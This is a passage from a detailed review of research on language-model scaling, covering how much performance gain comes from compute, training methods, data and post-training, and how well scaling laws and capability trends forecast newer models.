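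### A large gain that explains few of the differences

Mertens and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in models' scores each factor explains. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32%, and 47% is residual. Depending on the sample, shared progress explains 3–10% and the developer explains 14–34%.

A 7.5-fold gain can explain so little because these percentages describe differences between models in a sample, and a factor that helps many models equally creates few differences between them. Suppose half the models in a collection have 1,000 times the compute of the other half, and half the models at each compute level use newer methods that improve performance as much as ten times the compute would. On a logarithmic scale, compute separates models by three units and methods by one. Variance depends on the square of these distances, so compute explains 90% of the variance and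 methods 10%, although every newer model received a tenfold gain. If all the models used the newer methods, methods would explain none of the variance, even though the gain would be just as large.

In the real sample, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, a difference far larger than a factor of 7.5. This helps explain how Liu and colleagues could predict MMLU scores to within about four points from size and data alone. A scaling law with no term for the year can predict well across a very wide range of sizes even if methods have improved considerably.

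The same reasoning doesn't fully resolve the conflict with the Performance Law. A shift of 0.692 in log-odds would raise a score of 50% to about 67%, a rise much larger than the law's average error of 3.8 points. For major developers alone, the estimated shift adds less than 8 points in the middle of the scale and may be zero. Wu and Tang tested mostly models from well-known developers, so the smaller shift is the fairer comparison and the conflict is milder.

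Differences between companies are larger than the shared gain. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even among models from the same company, after allowing for the release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Company terms therefore deal with only part of Whitfill's objection, because developers may also decide how much compute to give a model after seeing how promising it is.

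Scale accounts for most of the improvement at the frontier. The best early model in the sample, Llama 2 70B, had an adjusted score of 30.2%, and the best late model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with about 5,000 times the compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the change of company +0.3, while GPT-4.5's residual was worse by 1.3. On these figures, the extra compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. By the team's accounting, scale explains 77% of the early model's performance and 88% of the later one's.

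However, OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the regression relies on an outsider's estimate. When Mertens and colleagues removed all models whose compute was estimated this way, the best late model became DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. Compute then accounted for 1.5 of the 1.8 rise calculated from the two scores, so it was still the largest factor but no longer explained the whole gain. The study also leaves out reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. Including ten of them made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale.

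Among small models, better methods matter much more. In early 2023, the least compute any major developer had used to reach an adjusted score of 15% was 10^23.1 operations, for Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. In the regression, shared progress and the companies' own methods account for about equal parts of that reduction. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on about 100 billion tokens, and the 10^21.4 figure covers only the retraining. Much of the saving was possible only because Nvidia had already trained the larger model.

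## Rebuilding older training methods to measure what improved

To avoid biased estimates of progress, Whitfill proposed varying methods deliberately instead of inferring their effects from released models. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT took this approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised). They trained small language models on the same text with methods from different years, and compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same pretraining loss. Differences between companies can't distort this comparison, because one team trained every model and chose all the scales.

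The team treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If an old method reaches a certain loss with compute C and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. When f is constant, the new method's loss curve is the old one shifted sideways by a fixed factor, so a single number describes the improvement at every scale. When the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and a measurement on small models will understate the gain for large ones.

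### Four set-ups

| Set-up | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | Components that were standard by about 2023 |
| Older transformer | The same network with four components put back to roughly their 2017 form |
| Older transformer with Kaplan's proportions | The older transformer with the balance of parameters and tokens that developers used before Chinchilla |
| LSTM | A strong version of the network that came before the transformer |

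An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly. The four components are the activation function in the feed-forward block, the encoding of each token's position, the normalization that keeps values in a workable range between layers, and the learning rate schedule.

The results for the version with Kaplan's proportions come from a calculation rather than separate training runs. In 2020 Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. The calculation uses Hoffmann's later loss law to estimate how much following that advice raises the loss for a given amount of compute.

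The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Even the largest was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3. A badly tuned old method would make progress look bigger than it was, so the team tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network.

### Small gains that overlap

To test changes one at a time, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

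| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position signals | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward block | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

None of the four transformer components doubles efficiency on its own, and their gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates predicts that the modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the older one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Almost all of that gap comes from the four components, because the gain from the LSTM to the older transformer is about sixfold in both calculations.

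The team suggests that the parts of a good design suit one another, so removing one modern component at a time exaggerates what each contributed. They note that a Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. But the figure of 1.33 is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, and reading the gain directly from individual training runs gives 2.7. For the full change from the LSTM, the direct reading gives 5.9 instead of 7.9, so the overlap is clear for the full set of changes but less certain for the four alone.

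Either saving would be hard to detect by applying a scaling law fitted to recent models to earlier ones. If a saving is treated as a proportional increase in training tokens, a 1.33-fold saving is worth about 1.5 points under the Performance Law, and a 2.7-fold saving about five. The law's average error is 3.8 points.

### Why the LSTM falls further behind

The team then trained each kind of network at a range of sizes and fitted

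L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no method can remove. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Tenfold compute therefore removes about 19% of the modern transformer's reducible loss, 18.5% of the older transformer's and 14% of the LSTM's.

The two transformers scale at almost the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as negligible, but if real, it would roughly double the modern version's advantage by the scale of 2023 models. The LSTM's scaling differs much more. By these exponents, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

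Extending the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives the following accounts.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The factor of 2.6 is close to the measured 1.33 multiplied by the twofold gain that the team took from other papers for mixture-of-experts models. The 22,000-fold estimate from the law with a year term is 6.5 times the total. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations might explain the difference, and so might an error in the exponents.

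The estimate depends heavily on extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations and it extends them by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the total from 485 to 35,860. The 2026 conference version gave 6,930, about twice the revised figure. LSTMs may also scale better than they did in these runs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs. The team acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap.

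Each change's estimated share of the gain varies less than the estimated total. The move to transformers and the better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the gain in every variation the team tried. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* puts their combined share at 91%, based on an earlier version of the analysis that extended the curves to 2025.

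The team used Hoffmann's original constants to calculate the 3.7-fold gain from better balance. With the constants that Besiroglu's team corrected, the same calculation gives about 2.4. This shouldn't change the total, because the training runs compare the LSTM with an older transformer that already has good proportions. It would attribute less of the total to better balance and more to the transformer.

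These results resolve much of the conflict between the Performance Law and the law that has a year term. Wu and Tang tested no LSTMs, and their formula already takes the balance of model size and data as an input. The constant sevenfold gain that Ho's team had estimated for the transformer left most of the conflict unresolved. Dividing the historical estimate by the 352-fold and 3.7-fold gains leaves about 17-fold, or roughly threefold every four years instead of 52-fold. But this result depends on the same long extrapolation.

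### Progress relative to what?

When two curves have different slopes, the measured pace of progress depends on which old method is the reference. Suppose an old method gains 5 points from every tenfold increase in compute and a new one gains 10, and both score 20 at 10²⁰ operations. A developer adopts the new method in the first year and then only buys more compute.

| Year | Compute | Score with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method |
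|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²¹ | 30 | 10²² | 10 |
| 2 | 10²² | 40 | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 3 | 10²³ | 50 | 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

Efficiency improves tenfold a year when measured against the old method, but not at all when measured against the method the developer was using in the first year. Both measurements are correct, even though nobody discovered anything after that year.

It is also difficult to divide the credit between scale and methods. The old method with 10²¹ operations scores 25, and the new method with 10²³ scores 50. Changing only the method would add 5 points, and changing only the compute would add 10. The remaining 10 points appear only when both change. Shapley values, which Ho's team used, would give half of those points to each cause. This is a reasonable convention, but no measurement could show that it is correct.

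Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic version of the example, using a series of ever larger modern transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary modern transformer, because their advantage over it is a constant factor of two.

The estimate of zero for scale-dependent gains in 2023 assumes that mixture-of-experts layers help equally at every scale, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which their advantage grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but if either is right, the estimate for 2023 is too low.

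### Byrnes and the one-time switch

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes (2026), who works on AI safety and has never trained a language model, draws on these experiments to guess that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and its proper settings, have reduced the training compute needed by less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. His estimate includes two- to threefold for mixture-of-experts layers, under 1.5-fold for the components that Gundlach's team tested, and another twofold for newer tricks.

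Byrnes attributes most of the historical estimate to the effect in the example above, where efficiency seems to grow every year although methods stand still. A commenter on the article doubted this, because the estimate's data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different amounts of compute. If methods had stood still, a later model would be no better than an earlier one of the same scale, and the fit should find no effect of the year. The objection is good in principle, but Ho's preferred law has the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so it will tend to underestimate how much transformers gain from scale. Because the largest transformers are also mostly the latest, the fit can attribute the rest of that gain to the year.

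Another commenter objected that the experiments covered only six of more than forty innovations, and that a newer optimizer called Muon may halve the compute needed on its own. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the team was trying to explain the estimate for 2012 to 2023, which excludes most of the newer methods. That answers the criticism of the paper, but Byrnes's total since 2018 still seems more like a guess than a measurement.

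As a rough check, Byrnes also compared GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while training nanochat to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests costs $73. The 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (sixfold), better data (eightfold), better learning methods (fivefold) and software that makes fuller use of the hardware (2.5-fold). Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to the right total, so they show only that such a breakdown is possible. Both models are transformers, so the saving doesn't include any gain from the switch to transformers, the largest item in the accounts for 2023.

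Anson Ho, whose regression Byrnes was criticizing, largely accepts that some gains depend on scale. But in an article for Epoch AI, Ho points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only as compute grows can't explain that improvement, which Ho thinks probably came from better data.

### Davidson on how often companies measure

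The question matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster while computing power stays roughly constant. If past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, they are a poor guide to what would happen without that growth. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 under actual compute growth with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

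Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes an explosion less likely but argues that the effect is small. The size of the bias depends on how much compute grew between the two methods. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company instead uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5 times.

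The exponents from the MIT experiments support this reasoning. The move from LSTMs to transformers was the most scale-dependent change the team measured in training runs, yet a threefold increase in compute would inflate the gain from it by a factor of only about 1.5. Over the seven orders of magnitude between the small experiments and the 2023 compute budget, the same difference in exponents inflates the gain about 500-fold. A company that compares its methods every few months therefore gets a nearly unbiased rate of progress, but a comparison of 2023 with 2012 does not give one. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, though, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

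Frequent measurement also can't reveal improvements that researchers would have noticed only at a larger scale. Forethought argues that such improvements become easier to find as compute grows, because even a poor implementation will then beat a well-tuned older method.

A backward fit resembles Davidson's comparison with the smaller model because it estimates what recent methods would have achieved at the old models' scale. If the gains from newer methods grow with compute, this estimate will be smaller than one made at today's scale. Newer methods could therefore have helped the biggest models of 2024 more, even though the residuals for Gopher and Chinchilla are small. In the Performance Law's residuals, most of the unexplained improvement is instead in small models, but practice with multiple-choice questions may account for much of that.

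### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments can't detect improvements in data. They cite another team's claim that one carefully filtered dataset gave a tenfold gain, but most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

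Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipe gives a 44-fold improvement, but changing both together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This looks like the same kind of overlap that Gundlach's team found between transformer components. Patel and Han still describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

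The tests may have favoured some datasets. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and nobody gave the models equal practice before testing them. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think such material helps little on these tests. If so, some of the 12-fold gain may come from a better match between the training text and the tests, the problem that Dominguez-Olmedo's team studied.

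Gains from better data may also shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The gain from filtering would then shrink as models grow, while the gain from the transformer would increase. Even if better data contributes more than better methods at 10¹⁹ operations, it might not for the largest models.

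### Larger training runs and post-training

Some improvements make larger training runs possible without reducing the number of operations they need. Examples include steadier training and software such as FlashAttention, which makes a transformer run faster on the same chips. Patel and Han suggest that enabling larger runs was the main contribution of research on model design. An experiment that counts operations in small, stable runs would miss most of that contribution.

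None of these experiments included post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models helps about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use much more computation for each answer. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, describes 2022 to 2024 as mainly a time of scaling up and sees signs that new methods have contributed more since. One of them is reinforcement learning, which began to work partly because base models had become good enough to get some reward.

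This kind of training reinforces successful attempts, so a model that never solves a problem can't learn from it. Forethought therefore expects the benefit to depend strongly on scale, though nobody has measured how it changes with compute. The method might have produced no gain in models with 29 million parameters.

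## Predicting the next generation of models from the last

Wu and Tang mostly tested the Performance Law on models whose scores were already public, so forecasting future models is a fairer test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, made such forecasts in May 2024. In 2026, Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford took a related approach in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitting curves to the best models of one period and checking them against the models of the next.

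### Forecasts registered in advance

Ruan's team collected the scores of 77 open base models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a few underlying factors can summarize all eight scores. The team extracted the factors with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that differ most between models. One factor, which the team interprets as general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a factor for reasoning and another for programming brought the total to about 97%.

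The method assumes that

factors = θ × log(C) + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β × factors + α.

Each model family has its own θ and ν, because developers differ in how much ability they get from their compute, but β and α are the same for every family. The team can therefore predict a model's score on a new task from its scores on the common tests, without knowing its compute. The team used weaker models to predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on a set of tasks for AI agents, and was off by about 1.5 points.

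For most of the registered forecasts, the team fitted its formulas to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B. It published the formulas and promised to check them after four months. By September 2024 it had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2 72B. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in points, calculated from the published figures, which appear to cover both the newer models and the stronger models the team had held back in May.

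| Task | Forecast from common tests | Forecast from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 11 | 25 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 10 | 35 |
| GSM8K with direct answers | 5 | 9 |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | 8 | 21 |

The forecasts from common tests stayed fairly accurate, and they were more accurate than the forecasts from compute on every task. Compared with earlier results, they did worst on GSM8K with direct answers, where the typical error had been 2.7 points before the team added the newer models. The team calls these predictions "a bit off".

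Registering the forecasts mattered because some of the team's choices had a large effect on the predictions. The typical error on subtraction was about 60 points with one or two factors instead of three, and 22 with four. The team chose three partly because three predicted best, which makes the accuracy on models it already had less impressive, but the newer models couldn't have influenced that choice.

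But the forecasts could succeed even if methods were improving quickly. Suppose a developer finds a better training method, and its next model gains ten points on the common tests with the same compute. Those scores are inputs to the forecast, so the predicted score on a new task rises too, and the better method doesn't cause a forecast error. Accurate forecasts therefore show that the relationship between abilities stayed stable, but not that the compute needed to reach them did.

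Better methods would instead change θ and ν. A tenfold increase in compute raises the general factor by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.17 in the BLOOM family, from 2022. On these fitted lines, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, used about seven times the compute that Llama 2 would have needed for the same general ability, while the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model used no more than Llama 2 would have. BLOOM's developers trained it on many languages, which probably lowered its scores on English tests, and small models that guess on MMLU make a family's line flatter. Still, the compute-equivalent gain again depends on scale.

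### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang and Jin's team used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Five of the leaderboard's six tests are the harder tests that Dominguez-Olmedo's team also used, and the sixth, IFEval, measures how well a model follows instructions. Most entries are post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models. The team counts only the base model's pretraining compute, so every version of Llama 3 8B has the same C, regardless of its post-training.

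For each test, the team estimated a capability boundary, which is a score near the best that models reach with a given amount of compute. It used the 98th percentile of scores rather than the record, because records rise just because more people submit models, and one suspicious entry can set them. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 8%. Such outliers affect the 98th percentile much less.

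The paper fitted the boundary by quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalizes errors above and below the curve equally, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. Here, the penalty is 0.98 for a model one point above the curve and 0.02 for a model one point below it. Suppose 100 models have the same compute, and two of them are above the curve. Raising the curve by one point would reduce the total penalty by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 for the models above it and add 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 for the models below it, so the total would stay the same. If three models were above the curve, raising it would reduce the total.

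The boundary has the form

score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, and the team doesn't allow b to be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary.

### Fitting one period and testing the next

The team divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. It fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested that boundary on the next period. It compared models only where the two periods' ranges of compute overlapped, so it never had to extrapolate a boundary.

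If the boundary hasn't moved, 98% of the next period's models should score at or below it. The coverage error is the actual share minus 98%. If only 95% of the newer models score at or below the boundary, the error is −3 percentage points, a sign that the best models now score higher for the same compute.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points in every comparison. On MATH Level 5, more of the newer models scored above the boundary than predicted, most clearly in the earliest comparison. The same happened on IFEval to a lesser degree. The largest errors were in a few groups of models with medium to high compute.

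A coverage error of 2 points is weak evidence that the boundary is accurate. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so even a boundary that is far too high has an error of only +2. An error of −2 means that twice as many models beat the boundary as expected, and coverage doesn't measure how far above it they are. Averaged over all six tests, the coverage error was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The team also compared the two using the regression's own penalty, which does take distance into account, and the S-curve's penalty was 21% lower on the next period's models. So compute helps to predict the best scores, but the coverage error is small largely because the models changed little in a few months.

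They changed so little partly because many of the "new" models were built on older base models. Llama 3 8B came out in April 2024, yet 197 entries from January to March 2025 were versions of it, more than in any earlier period. These entries can show progress in post-training but not in pretraining.

In a longer, more informative test, the team evaluated another 2,400 open models from April 2024 to March 2026, a year past the end of the leaderboard, including newer families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard still lay above nearly all the best scores, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5. There the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute, and hardly at all for those with little. But many of the models in this test were also built on older base models. Of the 1,346 whose base models the team lists, about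 70% were built on versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 or the Llama 3 series.

### Mathematics moved much more than knowledge

To compare the effects of size and time, the team fitted another model using parameter count instead of compute. In this model, the log-odds of the boundary score depend on the logarithm of the parameter count and a smooth trend over time, and the effect of size can differ between an early and a late period. The first two rows of the table give the team's estimates for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the other rows are calculated from its results.

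| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable score at the earliest date | 3% | 15% |
| Attainable score at the latest date | 94% | 52% |
| Rise in log-odds | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Attainable score at the latest date with ten times the parameters | 99% | 76% |

Small models went from failing almost every hard mathematics problem to solving nearly all of them. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions depend on knowledge, they are still far behind large models. Even when measured in log-odds, which stretch out the ends of the scale, their rise in mathematics is more than three times their rise on MMLU-Pro, so the difference is not just an effect of where each test's floor and ceiling lie.

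The ceiling matters for the claim that mathematics no longer depends on size. In log-odds, the late effect of size is larger on MATH Level 5 (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). This is easy to miss because a model that scores 94% can gain only a few points from being bigger, while one that scores 52% can gain 24. These gains are from the last row of the table, which assumes that the team used natural logarithms. On a harder mathematics test, large models might still have a clear lead.

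Models with similar parameter counts can also differ widely in training compute. Llama 13B was trained on one trillion tokens and the later Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so the smaller model used about nine times the compute. Some of the rise from 3% to 94% must therefore come from longer pretraining, which helps reconcile the rise with the finding that the mathematics boundary hardly moved at low compute.

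Longer pretraining is unlikely to explain all of the gain in mathematics. The team also fitted boundaries without splitting the data by date. At 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens, these boundaries are at 54% on MATH Level 5 and 56% on MMLU-Pro. The latest estimates for 13-billion-parameter models are 40 points higher on MATH Level 5 and 4 points lower on MMLU-Pro. The comparison is rough because the newest small models may have been trained on even more tokens, but extra tokens should have raised both scores.

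On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary for their compute, so post-training adds little. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, they score far below it. Developers therefore had much more room to raise mathematics scores without changing pretraining, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is a likely cause of the improvement. Among mostly closed leading models, scores on GPQA's hardest subset rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 showed no such pattern.

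An older version of the leaderboard gives similar results. The best scores on GSM8K rose sharply between the leaderboard's first two periods, but by the third, the best scores on all six tests had stopped improving. By then, MMLU was the only test on which more compute still clearly raised the best scores.

Leaked questions could also have inflated the mathematics scores. The team checked for leaks of a 2025 mathematics competition by comparing 90 models' scores on it with their scores on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). That is mildly reassuring about the competition, but the comparison can't rule out leaks of the older problems, which were public before any of these models came out. Training on the test task could also have inflated scores.

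### Why facts take up parameters

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish retrieving knowledge, which means recalling information with little or no change, from reasoning, which means combining or transforming information through intermediate steps. Most tests require both. A small model gains a lot from learning a method for solving equations, because the method works on any number of problems. A fact such as a museum's founding year helps only with questions about that museum, and a model that hasn't stored it can't work it out by reasoning.

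*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. Better training can help a model use more of its capacity, but can't remove the limit. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits, or roughly two to five parameters.

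Li tested whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size, using 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Using 100 models with known release dates, Li estimated that scores at the same size rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. If factual recall had improved as fast as the Densing Law implies, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month.

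The result is strong evidence against the Densing Law for obscure facts, but it does not rule out slower progress, because the upper end of Li's margin of error is about 4 points a year. Li also dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which favours a link with size.

Other researchers have found the same general pattern with more variation. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall rises with the logarithm of parameter count across 16 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Size explains 79% of the variation in recall. Llama models do consistently better than the trend and Gemma and Qwen models do worse, so training data or methods seem to matter too. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that knowledge recall keeps improving as models grow, while most of the gain in adjusting an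 answer through reasoning comes between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Reasoning can also improve recall, which makes the contrast less clear. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), every model tested was more likely to give a correct answer at least once in several attempts when it reasoned first. For Qwen3-32B on one set of factual questions, the chance nearly doubled in some cases. Weaker models benefited most, apparently because they had stored facts that they couldn't retrieve without reasoning. A new training method could therefore raise a small model's knowledge scores without adding any knowledge, but only on facts the model had already stored.

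### From forecasts to backward fits

A boundary that correctly predicts the next period's best scores should also work in reverse over the same interval. The results for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR therefore make it more plausible that a law fitted to recent models could also fit slightly older ones because the boundary changed little. The mathematics results show that this depends on the test, since a law fitted to the MATH Level 5 scores of 2026 would greatly overestimate the scores of 2024 models with the same number of parameters.

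The periods are too short to show much about a backward fit over several years. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly saving in compute, which is only 1.6-fold in three months. After equal fine-tuning, MMLU scores rise by roughly 14 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so this saving would shift them by less than 3 points per quarter. That could easily go unnoticed between neighbouring periods, but it would add up to 11 points in a year and more than 30 in three. The further models up to March 2026 are better evidence against such a fast rate on knowledge tests, because an 11-point shift should have been visible, but the evidence is weakened because so many of them had old base models.

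The test is also limited because it compares models only over overlapping ranges of compute. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show whether a curve can predict models much smaller or larger than those it was fitted to. Wu and Tang did use their law to make such predictions, most boldly for a model with 125 trillion parameters. Nearly all the models in the test from period to period were also open, so it can't rule out faster progress inside the leading companies.

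The Performance Law predicts a typical developer's score, while a capability boundary follows the best results at each level of compute. If weaker developers catch up with stronger ones, typical scores rise but the boundary doesn't move. This probably caused some of the drift across the Llama generations.

Counting only pretraining compute affects the mathematics results most. If developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning, or let models write far longer answers, scores will rise at the same C. Some of the improvement that seems to come from better methods would then come from compute the study left out. This affects the knowledge tests less because post-training does little to raise their scores.

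Wu and Tang chose MMLU, which is closer to the knowledge tests than to MATH Level 5, so newer methods made relatively little difference to the scores. The Performance Law's good fit to Gopher and Chinchilla is therefore compatible with rapid progress in mathematics after 2024, which a law for MMLU scores couldn't have shown.

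## Capability trends that sped up after 2024

The laws covered so far predict performance from a model's size, data or compute, sometimes with a year term added. A trend in calendar time is simpler because it fits a line to the best score at each date, with the release date as the only input. The two such trends that get most of the attention both became steeper during 2024. A line fitted to the years since then therefore underestimates earlier models, whereas the Performance Law overestimates them.

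### Two scales that cover many years

Because every test has a floor and a ceiling, no single one works for the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking many tests together. It uses the S-curve of Ho, Denain and colleagues, with c for a model's capability and d for a test's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (c − d)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and α is a slope that differs between tests. On a test with a large α, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The fit estimates every c, d and α together. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but models that took both an old test and a new one connect the two. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. As Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains, the scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between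 those two models.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, compares models with human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. Of the 170 tasks, 66 were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others took between a minute and 30 hours. A task's length, t, is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For each model, the team fitted

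chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the ratio is five, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, on 20% of five-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

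Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). They already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It also found that growth in METR's series was 40% faster after October 2024.

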